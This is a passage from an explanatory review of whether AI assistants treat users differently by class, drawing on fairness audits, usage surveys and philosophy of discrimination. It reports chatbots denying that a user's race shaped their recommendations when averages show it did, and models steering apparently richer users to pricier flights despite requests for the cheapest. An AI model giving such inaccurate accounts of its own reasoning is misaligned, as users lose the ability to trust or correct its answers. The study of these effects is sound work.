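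The effects of some topics are harder to explain. Models recommended medical attention more often after conversations about pets or adventurous holidays, and less often after requests for creative writing. After a discussion of abortion, Gemma's legal answers became more favourable to the user and Qwen's became less favourable.

Topic and demographic inference are hard to separate for class, although the researchers present them as alternatives. A model that inferred users' wealth from their chats and adjusted its advice would recommend higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about budget travel. It would also predict that people who discuss luxuries are ineligible for benefits. But a model could produce the same salary pattern without inferring anything about the user, if expensive subjects simply raised the figures it gave.

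Neither dataset records income, so the study can't show whether answers differ by income. Both record education, and PRISM also records employment status. The differences by education were small, among the smallest in the study, but education and income are only loosely related, so differences by income could still be larger.

In about three quarters of the conversations in the Community Alignment Dataset, the organisers supplied the first message from a list of 560, so a participant who opened with a question about luxury travel was not necessarily rich. The effect on salary therefore comes from the text of the conversation, and a poor user who asked about a five-star hotel on behalf of an employer would presumably get the higher figure too.

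In ordinary use, people choose their own topics, and their choices vary with age, education and class. In PRISM, younger people talked more about job searches, which helps explain why the salaries recommended to them were slightly lower. People with more education talked more about travel. The survey by Bassignana and colleagues found that topics differed clearly between classes. A model that reacts only to topics will therefore still treat classes somewhat differently on average.

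It is less clear how much of the difference between groups comes from the topics they discuss. When the researchers added topic to their formulas, the influence of demographic traits fell by only about 15%. PRISM's topics are broad, with 22 categories covering 70% of the conversations, and narrower ones might have accounted for more of that influence.

Topic also explains only part of the variation between individuals. In PRISM, Gemma's salary recommendations to two people who shared both a topic and a demographic group differed by $1,483 on average. The average difference was $1,508 for pairs who differed only in group, $1,677 for pairs who differed only in topic, and $1,681 for pairs who differed in both.

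The researchers told Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group, but this did not remove the differences between groups. The number of significant differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions and from 15 to 14 for benefits, and stayed at 18 for salary. An instruction about groups may do little if the models are reacting to the subject of the earlier chat.

Researchers recruited and paid the people in all of these conversations, and the final question was unrelated to the earlier conversation. In a real chat, someone who asks about salary has often been discussing their career already, which gives the model more relevant information and perhaps more signs of class.

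### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested ChatGPT on 1.1 million real user prompts, all in English, from late 2023 and early January 2024. All came from subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, so the sample leaves out people who used only the free version.

The researchers tested six OpenAI models by taking the first message of each chat and having the model answer it again as if the user had a different first name. They used only the first message because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The names suggested that the user was a woman or a man, and Asian, Black, Hispanic or White.

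Another language model then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. It wasn't told who had received which answer. In one example, the user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting classroom projects to a woman and circuit projects to a man could count as a harmful stereotype.

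Some pairs will fit the stereotype by chance. If both women and men get education half the time and engineering half the time, then a quarter of all pairs will match it. Another quarter will show its opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

*H* = P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair shows the reverse).

With equal treatment, *H* is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Such effects can also be fragile. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in the ECE request, the answers for both names followed the same distribution.

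Over random prompts, *H* for gender was below 0.1% in every model. It was higher for open-ended requests and highest when users asked for a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For every other model, it stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks the researchers examined. *H* was generally lower for race, but human raters agreed less with the model's judgements about race than with those about gender. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of answers by gender or race.

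The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large before this stage. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o-mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. At least for names and gender, later training appears to weaken biases that the model learned from human text.

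ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a million chats would include about 150 net cases (1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.001) in which a name led to a harmful gender stereotype. Any one user would rarely encounter such a case, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

The study is at best indirect evidence about class. Many first names carry some information about class, but Eloundou and colleagues sorted names only by gender and race. Swapping the name also leaves the message's topic and wording unchanged, which seem to reveal more about class than a first name does. So low rates for names don't show that ChatGPT ignores class cues such as a mention of an overdraft or a question about food banks.

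OpenAI has kept using a smaller version of the test. The system card for GPT-5.6, which covers the model's safety tests, describes more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a name and then makes a request. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, and it divides the resulting score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. This version compares only male with female names, so it is narrower than the 2024 study and doesn't cover class. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 system card also includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

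### What a live product knows about its user

A product can pass its model many things besides a user's name. According to Eloundou and colleagues, the user's name was ChatGPT's most common stored memory in 2024. By September 2026, ChatGPT users could also connect outside services through plug-ins and let the model act in them. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover this use. A connected mailbox could supply the kind of financial detail that changed prices in the flight experiment.

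The same document describes a live product that changes its answers because of an inferred trait, in this case age. To protect teenagers, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits to users who are "known or predicted to be under 18", for example on romantic role-play and age-restricted goods. This shows that a provider can estimate something about users, pass the estimate to the model and train the model to act on it. OpenAI has published its rule on age, but without such a document, users would find it hard to tell a deliberate policy from a habit the model had picked up in training.

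A model can receive a user's rough location without the user mentioning it, because the location can be estimated from an internet address. In Mahajan's experiment, location affected GPT-4o's wealth estimates, but the prompt named the place. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a product does with a location it infers.

None of the studies discussed here tests whether an assistant changes its answer when the only difference is the user's device or subscription plan. The Orbitz case makes this plausible, but it isn't evidence about chatbots. A fair test would use new accounts with empty memories and send the same request many times from, say, a cheap phone and an expensive laptop.

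It would be harder to test whether an assistant treats paying customers as richer people. Free and paying users may get different models, whose answers can differ without any inference about the user. Researchers would have to compare free and paying users who get the same model.

### Which assistant people use

Rich and poor people can also get different answers because they use different assistants. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. The survey's list of services included an invented one, "Clarity AI", and Epoch AI removed everyone who said they had used it. The table shows the household incomes of each service's users.

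| Service | Under $50,000 (%) | $100,000 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4 | 79.8 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14.6 | 63.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.2 | 60.3 |
| Grok | 21.6 | 56.2 |
| Google Gemini | 19.6 | 55.9 |
| Meta AI | 32.1 | 36.5 |
| All US adults | 24 | 50 |

Claude's users are by far the richest group. The figure is based on only 201 users, but even the low end of its 90% confidence interval, 75.2%, is above the high end of every other service's interval in the table. Of the six services, only Meta AI has users who are poorer than the population.

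The table gives the incomes of each service's users. Bayes' rule turns this into the share of each income group that uses a service:

P(uses it | income) = P(income | uses it) × P(uses it) / P(income).

In the first round of the survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 8% had used Meta AI and 3% had used Claude. An estimated 4.8% of adults in households with incomes of at least $100,000 used Claude (0.03 × 0.798 / 0.50), compared with 0.8% of those in households with less than $50,000. The estimates for ChatGPT are about 37% of the richer group and 22% of the poorer one, and for Meta AI about 6% and 11%. These estimates are rough because they combine usage figures from one round with incomes from all three.

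If rich users are more likely than poor users to choose the better of two assistants, they will get better answers on average, even if each assistant treats all its users alike. Suppose assistant X answers 90% of questions correctly and assistant Y answers 80%. If 80% of rich users and 40% of poor users choose X, and the rest choose Y, rich users get 88% correct answers on average and poor users get 84%. A matched-persona audit of either assistant would not detect this difference.

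The pattern also affects which users would be steered. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gap on flights among the thirteen models tested, but few people on low incomes use Claude directly. They may still use the model through another company's product, which the survey would not have counted.

AI use also varies with income. AEI's *Who Benefits from AI* cites a poll of US and UK workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. Jobs explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a survey in which people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely than free users to use AI for work, and those who paid for their own fell in between.

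### Free and paid models

A ChatGPT user's plan can determine which model answers them. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared three OpenAI models representing different levels of access to ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available to free users until February 2026, GPT-5.2-chat was the standard model when the test was run in March, and GPT-5.2-thinking was the paid flagship. Each model answered questions on 11 health subjects, with two wordings per subject and 20 repetitions of each wording, for a total of 1,320 answers.

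| Model | Average words | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 42.8 |

Higher scores on the reading-ease scale mean easier text, and US health authorities recommend roughly 60 to 80 for patients. All three averages are far below that. Scherr writes that no answer reached the recommended level, but he also reports a highest score of 70.2, which is within that range.

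The fairest comparison of free and paid access at the time is between the two GPT-5.2 models, because GPT-4o was no longer on the free plan. The paid model's answers had about 39% more words and were about as hard to read. The longer answers may cover more or just take longer to read. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether paying customers got better medical advice.

It also reports that the paid model's answers were the most biased, but this result is weak. The scores come from an automatic classifier, which gave the answers an average of 0.65 out of 1 for religious bias and 0.69 for age bias. These averages are strangely high for advice on subjects such as diabetes and fitness. Scores for the six kinds of bias were also highly correlated (0.86 to 0.98), so the classifier was probably responding to some general feature of the text.

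Scherr sent his questions directly to the models, not through the ChatGPT app, where free and paid access can be harder to separate. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, a router sent each request to either a faster model or a slower reasoning one, and smaller versions took over when users reached their limits. Someone on a free plan could therefore begin a conversation with one model and end it with a weaker one, for reasons unrelated to how rich they seemed.

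### What outsiders can't observe

If Robin and Jo compare screens and see that the assistant recommended different laptops, they can't tell whether the cause was a stored memory, their location, a different model or chance. Researchers with ordinary accounts have the same problem. They can create new accounts and control what they type, but new accounts lack the years of history that might matter most.

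Outsiders also can't rerun a stranger's conversation with one fact changed. OpenAI was able to rerun a million private prompts under different names, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that privacy prevents anyone else from reproducing their results directly. They did publish the text that ChatGPT used in 2024 to pass a user's profile to the model, so that others could imitate the product with any profile. A researcher could use this method to vary a user's income, but the imitation may not match the current product, which changes often.

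Researchers can also study chats that users donate. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes records of ChatGPT activity from December 2022 to December 2025, shared by 5,000 US survey panellists. Records like these show what people asked, and if researchers also knew the panellists' incomes, they could check whether richer and poorer people got different advice. They still couldn't see what advice one panellist would have got with another's chat history.

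To test convincingly whether a live product answers users differently by class, researchers need both the users' real incomes and a way to rerun their requests with the signs of wealth removed. Survey companies can collect the incomes, but only the provider can rerun the requests with all the other information its product had about the user.

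## Disclosure, users' preferences and tested remedies

Users can ask an assistant whether signs of their wealth affected its answer, but they can't rerun the conversation without those signs to check. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable assistants' replies to this question are. They studied race, but the same method would work for class.

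### Asking the assistant whether it tailored its answer

The researchers sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Half asked which US universities to consider, and half asked for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others used a dialect, mentioned something people associate with a group (such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities), or stated the user's race. The researchers also varied budgets and test scores to reduce the effect of perceived class.

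For a set of recommended places *R* and a racial group *g*, the researchers calculated

*S*(*R*, *g*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ (people of group *g* in *r* / all people in *r*),

where the sum runs over every place *r* in *R*. If three recommended neighbourhoods are 10%, 20% and 30% Black, the score for a Black user is 20%. Stating a race raised the score a lot for everyone except White users. Associated places and activities raised it less but consistently, and dialect barely changed it.

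Each user then asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The chatbots usually answered yes when non-White users had stated their race, but did so in at most 7.7% of cases when users had only hinted at it. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots recommended to Black users.

| Model | Answered yes | Did not answer yes | No sign of race in the request |
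|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8 | 17.8 | 11.3 |

Even when these chatbots did not acknowledge an influence, the Black share was 3 to 7 points higher than for users who gave no sign of race. Kantharuban and colleagues report significant differences of this kind for non-White users in every model, which slightly overstates the result. GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations scored 11.18% for Black users when it denied an influence and 11.17% for users who gave no sign of race.

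These are averages, so they don't prove that every denial was false. The chatbots probably also had no way to check whether their denials were true. A model asked about its earlier answer reads the conversation and writes a plausible explanation, and "I am Black" in the conversation makes "yes" the plausible answer. So if a user asks "Did you assume I was poor?", a yes or a no is weak evidence of whether the model did.

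When requests expressed the same concern about cost and differed only in dialect, the chatbots sometimes explained their choices differently, stressing part-time work to Black users and lenient admissions to Hispanic ones.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a more detailed self-check. The model gets three facts about a user, completes a task, and then labels each personal claim in its answer as stated in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. According to the paper's subtitle, such self-monitoring misleads.

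Assistants can also mention a user's finances when they have no bearing on the question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a plain explanation of a balance sheet. The model explained it correctly, then brought up the user's "new parenthood, financial anxiety, and sleep loss". Such a remark shows what information the model has about the user, but not whether that information changed the answer. A statement like "I've assumed you want to keep the cost down" is more useful to Robin because it gives the assumption behind the recommendation, which Robin can then correct.

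### Whether people want their details used

People don't always like the answers they get from an assistant that remembers them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants recruited through Prolific used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of 100 recent queries. They also added events from the past month. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each query twice, once with nine relevant entries from the person's profile and once without them. Participants chose between the two answers to their own queries. After discarding unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

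They also varied the instructions for using the entries. The table shows which answer people preferred, in per cent.

| Instruction to the model | With memory | Without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

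The middle row is best read as showing no clear preference. Even if all 821 judgements belonged to it, about 344 would favour the answer without memory and 318 the one with it. That difference of 26 is about what chance would typically produce if those 662 choices were random. The preference against memory in the bottom row is much larger.

These figures don't describe ordinary use, because participants judged only 15 of their 100 queries, and another model had picked the pairs of answers where memory made the largest difference that the person's profile supported. This left out queries where memory hardly mattered, and probably also some of the worst tailoring, where the assistant had made up facts about the user.

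Under the middle instruction, people preferred answers with memory from GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.7% to 59.5%). The overall figures in the table cannot be a weighted average of these three results, so the two breakdowns may cover different sets of judgements.

To find out what people were reacting to, the researchers fitted a formula to the 291 clearest preferences:

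*p* = σ(*b* + *w*·*x*).

Here *p* is the probability that someone prefers the answer with memory, *x* is a list of twelve features of the comparison, such as which answer is longer, and *w* is a list of their weights. People disliked unwarranted personal assumptions, which had a weight of −0.201. If the two answers were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, one standard deviation more of such assumptions would lower *p* from 50% to 45%. Layout had more influence on people's choices, and one standard deviation more headings would raise *p* from 50% to 66%.

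Automatic judges chose the answer with memory much more often than the participants did. In the same clear-cut comparisons, participants chose it 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 acting as a judge 67.2%, and a reward model (a program that scores answers for use in training) 81.1%. An assistant trained on such scores could tailor its answers more than users want.

None of this measures how people feel about tailoring by wealth. The researchers asked participants to leave out sensitive information, so debts and incomes probably seldom came up. *Tailored to you* suggests that using email archives or browsing history may affect users' perceptions differently from using the summaries and survey answers it tested. Someone might be pleased that an assistant remembers their job but object if it uses an overdraft warning to choose their flights.

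### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on fairness that no developer or user can override. Under it, the assistant should uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details", and should not show preference based on demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. In the section's example, two students named Mike and Maria submit the same proof and should get the same score.

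Under a weaker rule, which context can override, the assistant should not make personal comments the user didn't ask for. In one example, a user on video wears traditional clothing and asks for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines the user likes, because suggesting recipes "based on your outfit" would be "presumptuous and potentially offensive".

As worded, that rule covers comments but not silent assumptions. If a model suggested the same recipes without mentioning the outfit, it would make no personal comment, and the user would be less likely to notice the assumption. The fairness rule could still apply, depending on whether wealth counts as relevant context. The document also says that OpenAI generally hides a model's step-by-step reasoning from users, though it may show a summary. So if a model reasoned that Robin looked poor, Robin might never see that reasoning.

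OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. The models come closest to following them in cases like the Mike and Maria example, since changing the user's name rarely produced a harmful stereotype in ChatGPT's answers. GPT-5's price gap on flights is harder to reconcile with the fairness rule, especially the part of the gap that remained when users asked for the cheapest flight.

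The quotations come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly on teenagers and on false premises in questions. The notes mention no change to the fairness rule, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't list individually.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. The company wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself", so most of the document describes factors to weigh. This approach can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it gives an auditor less to test against. Claude models have behaved differently from task to task. Claude Opus 5 gave richer and poorer users similar salary advice, but Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps on flights and insurance.

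A written rule is most useful to outsiders if they can check whether models follow it. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that publishing its rules gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe tests OpenAI built to measure how well models follow those rules. A test for class could give a model the same salary question in two versions, one from a user who mentions boarding school and one from a user who mentions double shifts.

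### Showing users the profile and asking for facts

The Harvard dashboard let users see and change the model's estimate of their status. Users can correct a wrong estimate and leave a right one alone, which preserves useful tailoring. But the test with 19 people mainly recorded their opinions of the dashboard and didn't establish that it made answers more equal. The displayed estimates may also be wrong, since probes do much worse on real conversations.

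Stored profiles need the same kind of control. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used real conversations and found that models can overgeneralise from limited evidence and use personal details in ways that feel intrusive. It recommends that systems not treat inferred attributes as reliable memories until someone has verified them. Under that rule, if an assistant inferred from one remark that Robin was poor, it would have to check with Robin before saving the inference.

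Asking also works when there is no stored profile. In the test of investment advice by Bakshi and colleagues, a clarifying question removed most of the swing caused by one unreliable answer. The drawback is that questions take time. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's guess is right, *L* the loss to the user if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile if

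(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

In the earlier example of discount shops, a user who gave the cue had a 46% chance of being poor. If a wrong guess costs the user $50 and answering a question from the assistant takes $1 worth of effort, guessing "poor" has an expected cost of 0.54 × $50 = $27, compared with $1 for asking. Guessing would be better only if the assistant were more than 98% sure.

This calculation assumes that the assistant knows what to ask. In *PrefDisco* (2025), the model first works that out by selecting, from a large set of attributes that could shape an answer, the ones that matter for this user and task. For a physics explanation, it may matter whether the user likes analogies but not whether they are interested in ethics. For Robin's laptop, the budget and the course software matter, but Robin's parents' jobs don't. Some people would rather not state a budget, and an assistant could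 offer them laptops at several prices instead.

### Telling the model to ignore class, or hiding it

A developer can quickly add an instruction to ignore the user's status, but such instructions have worked unevenly. Telling Llama and Qwen to be fair to every group reduced the differences in some domains but not on salary. In the memory experiment, telling models to use memories only when doing so meaningfully improved the answer raised the share of people who preferred the tailored answer from 38.7% to 43.3%, though part of that gain could be chance.

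An instruction to ignore wealth could also lead a model to ignore things that follow from it, such as a budget the user has stated. The instruction "Use a budget only if the user states one" would preserve the stated budget, and it fits the finding that a price cap in the request nearly closed the gap on flights.

Removing cues from the prompt stops the model from reacting to them, but the model still has to assume something about the user. Kantharuban and colleagues found that requests with no sign of race got much the same recommendations as requests from White users. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o suggested were 39.2% White on average without a sign of race, and 39.3% when the request indicated that the user was White. Removing the cues got rid of the racial stereotypes but left everyone with recommendations that suited White users best.

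When a personal detail is missing, the class a model assumes seems to depend on which detail it is. In Mahajan's experiment, GPT-4o treated people with no stated caste as privileged and people with no stated education as uneducated. Removing one cue can also increase reliance on others. For example, hiding a user's job tended to widen the price gap on flights. Some cues can't be removed because they are the topic of the question, such as how to reduce debt.

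Jack and colleagues raise another objection to remedies that hide details about the user. They suggest that an assistant that recommends the same software to a one-person start-up and a large company may be failing to use relevant context. They acknowledge that their data can't settle this, because doing so would require an agreed standard for which details should affect which recommendations.

### Changing the model itself

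Researchers can also adjust a model's estimate of the user through activation steering. In the experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, steering returned the estimate to the status a user had stated, but it didn't reliably make the estimate neutral for users who had stated none. Steering preserves useful tailoring only if it targets the right status, and people using ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it themselves.

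Training can change a model for all its users. OpenAI's later training greatly reduced gender stereotypes linked to names, although it rewarded preferred answers in general, not equal answers specifically. The model of user preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could serve as a training reward to discourage unwarranted assumptions. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. The researchers have not yet used it to train an assistant.

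A more direct method is to penalise a model during training whenever matched users get different answers. Suppose the laptop that would serve Robin best, given what Robin can afford, costs $500, and the best one for Jo costs $900. If the model recommends prices *x* to Robin and *y* to Jo, training could minimise

(*x* − 500)² + (*y* − 900)² + *λ*(*x* − *y*)².

The first two terms reward good recommendations, the third penalises a gap, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the gap is 400 / (1 + 2*λ) dollars and the two prices average $700. With no penalty, the gap is $400 and both users get the right laptop. With *λ* = 1 it falls to $133, and with *λ* = 10 to $19. Robin then gets a recommendation for a $690 laptop, $190 more than the one that would suit Robin best, and Jo gets one for about $710.

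For salary advice, the penalty does not have this drawback. If the right figure for a job is $60,000 regardless of who applies, the first two terms have the same target and the best solution is $60,000 for both, however large *λ* is. A developer could therefore apply the penalty to questions where class should not matter, such as what salary to request or whether a rash needs a doctor, and leave it out of shopping advice. Someone would still have to decide which questions belong in which group.

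## Is tailoring by class helpful or discriminatory?

When an assistant recommends products at different prices to rich and poor users, whether the gap is helpful or discriminatory depends on why the answers differ and how the difference affects the user. Before a developer trains an assistant to tailor shopping advice but not salary advice to a user's class, someone has to explain why class may affect one and not the other, and measurements alone can't provide that explanation.

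### The case for tailoring

The argument for letting an assistant act on a guess about someone's means runs as follows:

1. Good advice often depends on what a person can afford.
2. People often ask for advice without saying what they can afford.
3. An assistant can estimate this from other things it knows about them.
4. So an assistant that uses its estimate serves people better than one that ignores it.

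Tailoring answers to a user's class or wealth seems helpful in some cases. Suppose Robin loses some shifts and asks how to cover the rent. Robin may qualify for housing or food aid without knowing it exists, and a good adviser would mention it. A patient who can't afford a $300 medicine may stop taking it, so a $15 alternative that works nearly as well could do more good. Someone with little schooling may learn nothing from an explanation written for a nurse.

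Giving everyone the same answer can also suit some groups better than others, as it did when chatbots had no sign of a user's race. An answer written for well-off people might tell the reader to keep six months' spending in the bank, see a private specialist and book a refundable fare. If Robin and Jo both got this advice, only Jo could use it.

The argument doesn't apply to requests about rashes or salaries, where a user's finances shouldn't affect the answer. When finances do matter, people often don't mention them. In a study by Choukhmane and colleagues, about half of the people who wrote to an AI adviser gave no dollar amounts. An assistant can fill in the missing information much better from a tax return than from a few chat messages.

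The conclusion also leaves open how the assistant uses its estimate. It could add something to the answer or leave something out, and adding rarely requires a good estimate. Let *p* be the probability that a user qualifies for a benefit, *B* what the benefit is worth, and *c* the cost of reading a sentence about it. Mentioning the benefit is worthwhile if

*pB* > *c*.

If a benefit is worth $1,200 a year and reading a sentence about it takes 50 cents' worth of attention, the sentence is worth including whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 2,400. An assistant could therefore mention the benefit to almost anyone who asks about covering the rent, including Jo, without guessing who is poor.

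An assistant's estimate of a user's wealth matters more when the answer has to be short. A list of five laptops can't cover every price, so a good guess makes the list more useful, while a wrong one leaves out laptops the user would have wanted.

### Wrong guesses and accurate averages

An assistant's guess about class is often wrong, as the Bayes' rule example showed. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped topics can even outweigh an income the user has stated. Defenders of tailoring can answer that ignoring the clues is also a guess, and that a standard answer will be wrong for many poor users.

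Some mistakes about a user's wealth are easier to notice than others. If an assistant wrongly assumes a user is rich and recommends a $1,500 laptop, the user will see at once that they can't afford it. But if the same assumption leads it to leave out a housing grant, the user may never find out that the grant exists.

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the average of a group they seem to belong to, for lack of information about the person. This can be unfair to the individual even when the average is correct. *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes, 2014) describes an employer who has twelve good candidates for five interviews and drops the two smokers after reading that smokers are less productive on average. The employer has nothing against smokers, and the research may be right, but one of the two might have been the best worker of the twelve.

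Scholes explains that such a rule can be profitable even if two groups are equally productive on average. A cautious employer may avoid a group whose members vary more or are harder to assess. Similarly, an assistant that has learned less about how poorer people use laptops might give them a safe, cheap suggestion, even though they want the same range of machines as everyone else.

According to Scholes, philosophers have mostly found lawful statistical discrimination unobjectionable because it doesn't judge anyone's moral worth. Scholes argues that it can still degrade job applicants and restrict their freedom. A common complaint is that it fails to treat people as individuals. Eidelson (2013) replies in *Treating People as Individuals* that this ideal allows generalisations but requires respect for a person's autonomy. On that view, an assistant may start from an average, but it would be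 wrong to base its answer on Robin taking the bus if it knew that Robin had saved for two years for a good machine.

Employers rely on averages partly because facts about individuals are expensive to collect. An assistant can ask the user for a budget in one line, so relying on averages is harder to justify.

### Hidden options and consent

In a shop, Robin can see the expensive laptops on the next shelf, but someone who gets five recommendations from an assistant can't choose one it left out, and won't know if class was the reason. All advice leaves things out, and few people want to read through 200 flights. The objection is strongest when the selection depends on something the user doesn't know about and so can't challenge.

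Users' satisfaction may be a poor guide to whether tailoring has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence, but fitted its arguments to some people's circumstances. This raised the rate of reconsideration from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. The researchers detected no change in seven ratings of the AI, including response quality, likeability and trust, though they may have missed small changes. The experiment also wasn't about class.

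Consent is another problem. Robin mentioned the bus only to explain a broken laptop, and can't correct an income estimate that the assistant never mentions.

Research on autism offers some evidence about what people want from an assistant that knows something sensitive about them. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships.

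The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would make people miss chances to grow. Wohn and colleagues sum this up as "One user's bias is another user's personalization" and argue that a difference between answers isn't enough to establish bias. They add that ignoring the disclosure would be strange, because people who mention autism usually expect it to affect the answer. People who mention a bus don't expect the assistant to adjust its answer to their class.

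Wohn and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on consent, propose that the use of personal information should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome. A silent guess about Robin's income is neither voluntary nor informed. A long questionnaire about income would be both, but it would also be a burden, and Wohn and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to balance detail against effort.

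Announcing a guess can also cause offence. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a profile that a model inferred from someone's academic papers, which mentioned "slightly awkward phrasing" and suggested that the author wasn't a native English speaker. The researchers found it during their own checks, not in sessions with users. Telling users that their spelling suggests they are poor would be no better. An assistant can avoid most of this by stating an assumption about the purchase instead of the person, such as "I've kept these under $400, but I can look higher."

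### Information given for another purpose

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in her theory of contextual integrity that privacy depends on whether information is passed on in ways that fit the setting where it was first shared. Under this theory, a doctor can tell a specialist about a patient's depression without violating the patient's privacy, but telling the patient's employer would violate it, because the patient had no reason to expect that.

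Priyanshu and colleagues apply this to agents that read email. If a user mentions a retirement account in an email and the agent uses this to choose a flight, the researchers count this as a breach even if the user ends up better off. They call the wider problem "adversarial delegation", in which a user hands over private information so that the agent can act for them, and the agent's recommendations then vary with the user's wealth although the user never asked for that.

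One reply is that the information never left the assistant, and that people connect a mailbox because they want help that takes their affairs into account. An employer might well thank a human secretary who saw an overdraft notice and booked a cheaper hotel. People haven't yet settled what they expect from an AI assistant in the same position, so it is hard to say which uses of the information breach those expectations.

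If the same secretary saw a large tax return and booked a business-class seat for an employer who had asked for the cheapest flight, the secretary would have to justify the booking. This decision and the earlier one both move financial information from the mailbox to a travel booking, but only this one ignores an instruction. Contextual integrity therefore can't fully explain what goes wrong in such cases.

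The theory is more useful for deciding what an assistant may carry from one task to the next. An old flight confirmation is relevant to booking a new flight, while a letter from a debt collector usually isn't. Deleting the letter may not be enough, because the assistant could still infer the debt from the rest of the mailbox. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that agents need limits on what they infer as well as on what they read, but the researchers don't say how to build such limits.

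### Small differences that add up

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that much of the harm of discrimination comes from many acts that each add a little to a group's disadvantage. Suppose slightly worse job advice lowers poor applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 9.8% per application. Someone who sends 50 applications would get 4.9 interviews on average instead of 5, a difference they would never notice. A million such applicants would get 100,000 fewer interviews in total.

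Critics of this view ask how anyone can be responsible for such a harm if each person's contribution makes almost no difference. This is a real difficulty in the case of an employer who turns down one applicant, but much less of one for a company that provides an assistant, because its training decisions affect every conversation with its model.

Small differences add up only if they are in the same direction. In the Chilean experiment, one model used more positive language for high-status names and another for low-status ones, so the effects might partly cancel for someone who used both. The flight recommendations are less reassuring, because models from different companies tended to steer the same fictional users towards expensive options. Small benefits also add up. If an assistant told a million poor users about a grant and 1% of them then claimed it, 10,000 people would be better off.

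### What makes discrimination wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* begins by defining discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have, which leaves open whether it is wrong. Some philosophers take "because" to mean that the trait was among the discriminator's reasons, a condition that is hard to apply to a language model. Others require only that the trait explain the disadvantage. The usual test is whether the person would have avoided the disadvantage without the trait, and a matched-persona audit roughly applies this test.

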